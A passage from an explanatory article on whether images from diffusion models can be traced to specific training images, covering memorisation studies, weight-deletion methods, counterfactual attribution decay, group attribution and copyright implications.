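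Niedoba and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap remains between patch formulas and real networks. The formulas' images have roughly the right structure, but they also have fine-grained artefacts and don't fit together as a whole. For now, nobody can use a patch formula to list the sources of a picture made by a large text-to-image system.

### Memorised training images

Sometimes the source of a picture is obvious because the model has reproduced a training image almost exactly. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured how often this happened in the systems of the time. For Stable Diffusion, they took 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They found near-copies of 107 of the images, or about 0.03%. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

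Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set. That rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion test also included many less duplicated images. Imagen also had the higher rate in a test on unusual images. It reproduced 3 of 500 that had no duplicates, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller training set were responsible.

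Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 duplicates. This overstates the role of duplication, because the researchers searched among duplicated images. But duplicates should still matter, because the ideal denoiser gives a training image that occurs 100 times 100 times as much total weight. In the one-pixel example, a noisy value of 0 is equally far from black and white, so the prediction is 0. With 100 white pixels and one black one in the training set, the prediction becomes 99/101 = 0.98.

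Small models trained on few images memorise more. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the collection. Developers have since removed more duplicates from their training data, which reduces memorisation.

### Does a memorised image have a location?

If a memorised image were stored in a few weights, a developer could delete it by removing them. Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, try to do this by switching off neurons or weights that respond unusually strongly to the image's prompt. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML 2026, disputes the assumption that memorised images are stored this way.

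Researchers worked with 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For images that the model copies almost exactly, they counted how many it still reproduced in at least one of ten attempts. They tested both the original prompts and denoiser inputs that don't correspond to ordinary text.

| Version of the model | Original prompts | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98% | – |
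| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The deletion methods had mostly stopped the prompt from producing the image, but other inputs could still produce it. An input tailored closely enough to a picture can make a model draw almost anything, so the researchers checked that inputs found with the same effort didn't reproduce images the model had not memorised. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar.

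Three further findings suggest that a memorised image has no single location. First, inputs that triggered the same image were even further apart than random ones. Second, the activations for 100 inputs that led to one image differed about as much as those for the prompts of 100 different memorised images, though slightly less in Wanda's layers. Third, the deletion methods chose different weights for different inputs that led to the same image. In most layers, the sets that Wanda chose for two such inputs had an intersection over union below 0.6. NeMo seemed more consistent, but mainly because it found nothing to remove in several layers, which counted as perfect agreement.

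These results are good evidence that activations for one prompt are not enough to find where a model stores an image, but weaker evidence that no shared location exists. The researchers compared activations at the first denoising step, and different inputs could still converge later. They also compared only the weights that NeMo and Wanda can select, and a better search might find others.

Changing the whole model worked much better than deleting selected weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that inputs that had triggered copies produced similar pictures instead. Afterwards, such inputs reproduced only 2% of the memorised images, and general image quality did not suffer. Fine-tuning with a LoRA, which changes the model much less, failed.

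### Removing one image at a time

Few generated pictures are near-copies of a training image, so researchers need a different way to test how a training image affected the rest. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) ask what the model would have generated if it had never trained on that image. If the picture would have been the same, the training image isn't responsible for it.

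They remove one unit of training data at a time. A unit can be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. They keep the prompt and the random noise the same, and generate the picture again after each removal. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single removal causes:

CR(y) = the largest value of d(y, y_−i) over all units i

Here y is the original picture, y_−i is the picture made without unit i, and d measures the difference between them. Suppose removing each of three units in turn changes the picture by 2, 1 and 9. The radius is the largest change, 9, and the third unit is the best candidate for attribution. If the changes were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, no unit would be a strong candidate.

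Retraining a model for each unit would take far too long, so Dai and Gifford designed a model with removable parts, called a diffusion ensemble. At every denoising step, it averages the predictions of several diffusion models, each trained on a different subset of the data. Four component models form six possible pairs, so each of six training images could go to a different pair. If image A went to components 1 and 2, switching off both leaves a model that has never trained on A but has trained on every other image, because each of those went to at least one of components 3 and 4. The number of components needed grows slowly with the number of units, and twenty are enough for 184,756 units.

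Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including digits, faces and artworks. They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and calculated the average radius. It fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law:

average CR = c × N^(−b)

where N is the number of training images and c and b are positive constants. If b were 0.25, for example, 16 times as much data would halve the radius. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for differences between pixels and 0.59 for differences in content as measured by CLIP. The researchers call this trend attribution decay. It also appeared separately among the six ensembles in which a unit was a person and the two in which it was an artist.

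### Could the method have caused the trend?

Switching off half the components removes one image's influence, but it also changes how strongly the other images are represented, which would tend to make the measured radius too large. Averaging several models might have the opposite effect, by diluting what any one of them has memorised. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment with ordinary diffusion models and real retraining. They used training sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits and trained a new model for each omitted image, making 1,282 models in total, including the two trained on all the images. The radius again fell significantly with more data. This is the most direct evidence for the trend, but it covers only very small training sets.

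A single image is a smaller fraction of a larger training set, which could explain the decay by itself. To test this, the researchers divided the digits into 96 units and removed one unit, about 1% of the data, at every training set size. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell in models that take text prompts or category labels, and when every image appeared equally often in training.

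A generated picture can, in principle, be completely independent of every unit. In a model of purely black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures (0.4%) stayed exactly the same whichever unit the researchers removed. For most pictures, then, "unattributable" means that the changes are small, and someone has to decide how small they must be to qualify.

Hunt and colleagues trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two sets of images with no picture in common. Early in training, models trained on the two sets generated nearly the same image from the same noise. If either set leads to the same picture, no single image in either set can be necessary to produce it.

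### False attribution by similarity

People often look for the source of a generated picture by finding the most similar training image. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the supposed source and generating the picture again. If the removed image was responsible, it should no longer be the closest match to the new picture.

Chance can also change which training image is closest, so the researchers corrected for this. Let p_1 be the probability that the attribution stays the same after they remove the supposed source, and p_2 the probability that it stays the same after they remove an unrelated unit. The false attribution rate is p_1/p_2. If p_1 = 0.6 and p_2 = 0.8, the rate is 75%.

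The error rate of nearest-neighbour matching rose with the size of the training set. A picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks most closely matched *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works from the training set changed the picture considerably. A picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most closely matched a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it largely unchanged. Similarity is therefore poor evidence of influence in a large training set. The test covered only nearest-neighbour matching, so more sophisticated attribution methods could have different error rates.

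### From small ensembles to commercial systems

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to individual images, people or artists is practically impossible for current commercial models. This goes well beyond the scale of their experiments, since some commercial models train on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as their largest ensemble. The trend makes it plausible that a typical picture from such a model depends very little on any one image, but a trend in averages doesn't rule out exceptions. A picture of an obscure person named in the prompt may depend on only a few training images, however large the collection is, and Dai and Gifford point out that large models can still produce near-copies. They suggest that a developer could avoid attributable pictures by generating new ones until one has a small enough radius, but this requires a model built for such removals.

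Removing one unit at a time can also miss real influence when the training data contains duplicates. In the earlier training set of 100 white pixels and one black one, the prediction for a noisy value of 0 is 0.9802. Removing one white pixel changes it only to 0.9800, so by this test no white pixel is responsible for the nearly white result, but removing all 100 changes the prediction to −1. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had duplicates on this scale, so a near-copy could count as unattributable if each duplicate were its own unit. Dai and Gifford also think redundancy causes attribution decay, and expect that removing duplicates might make pictures easier to attribute.

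Larger groups avoid part of this problem. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, ask how much worse a model would explain a picture if it had never trained on a whole category or artistic style. Their score for group k is

score_k = L(picture, full model) − L(picture, model without group k)

GUDA scores each group of training images by how much the group's absence from training would lower the log probability that the model assigns to a generated picture. A standard estimate, L, stands in for the log probability. If L is −100 for the full model, −130 for a model trained without dogs and −102 for one trained without cats, dogs score 30 and cats score 2. Retraining without each group would be slow, so GUDA fine-tunes the full model to behave as if the group had been absent.

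In a test on 2,048 generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, GUDA and full retraining agreed on the most influential of ten categories 72.7% of the time. GUDA took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. CLIP similarity agreed with retraining 66.2% of the time. DAS, a method that adds up scores for individual images, agreed 71.6% of the time but took about 17 times as long as GUDA.

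Artistic styles were harder to attribute. For 320 pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, GUDA picked the same one of 16 styles as retraining 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% for random guessing. The retrained models also started from the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, which might already have learned something about those styles, so the test measures only what a style contributed during fine-tuning.

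These results are compatible with attribution decay, because removing a CIFAR-10 category takes out a tenth of the training data and leaves far fewer substitutes than removing one image. The tests also differ, since Dai and Gifford check whether the picture changes, while Murata and colleagues check whether the same picture becomes less probable. GUDA always ranks the groups, so even the top group may not be responsible for much of the picture.

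### Copyright

Dai and Gifford note that unattributability could help a company argue that a picture doesn't derive from any particular protected work. The same argument could let companies avoid copyright protections by copying on a large enough scale. Gifford told MIT, in *When AI art has no author* (2026), that the result raises questions about fair use and how to compensate authors. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in the same article that courts would need other ways to assess copying. The question is already practical, since Disney, NBCUniversal and DreamWorks sued Midjourney in 2025, as Semafor reported in *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026).
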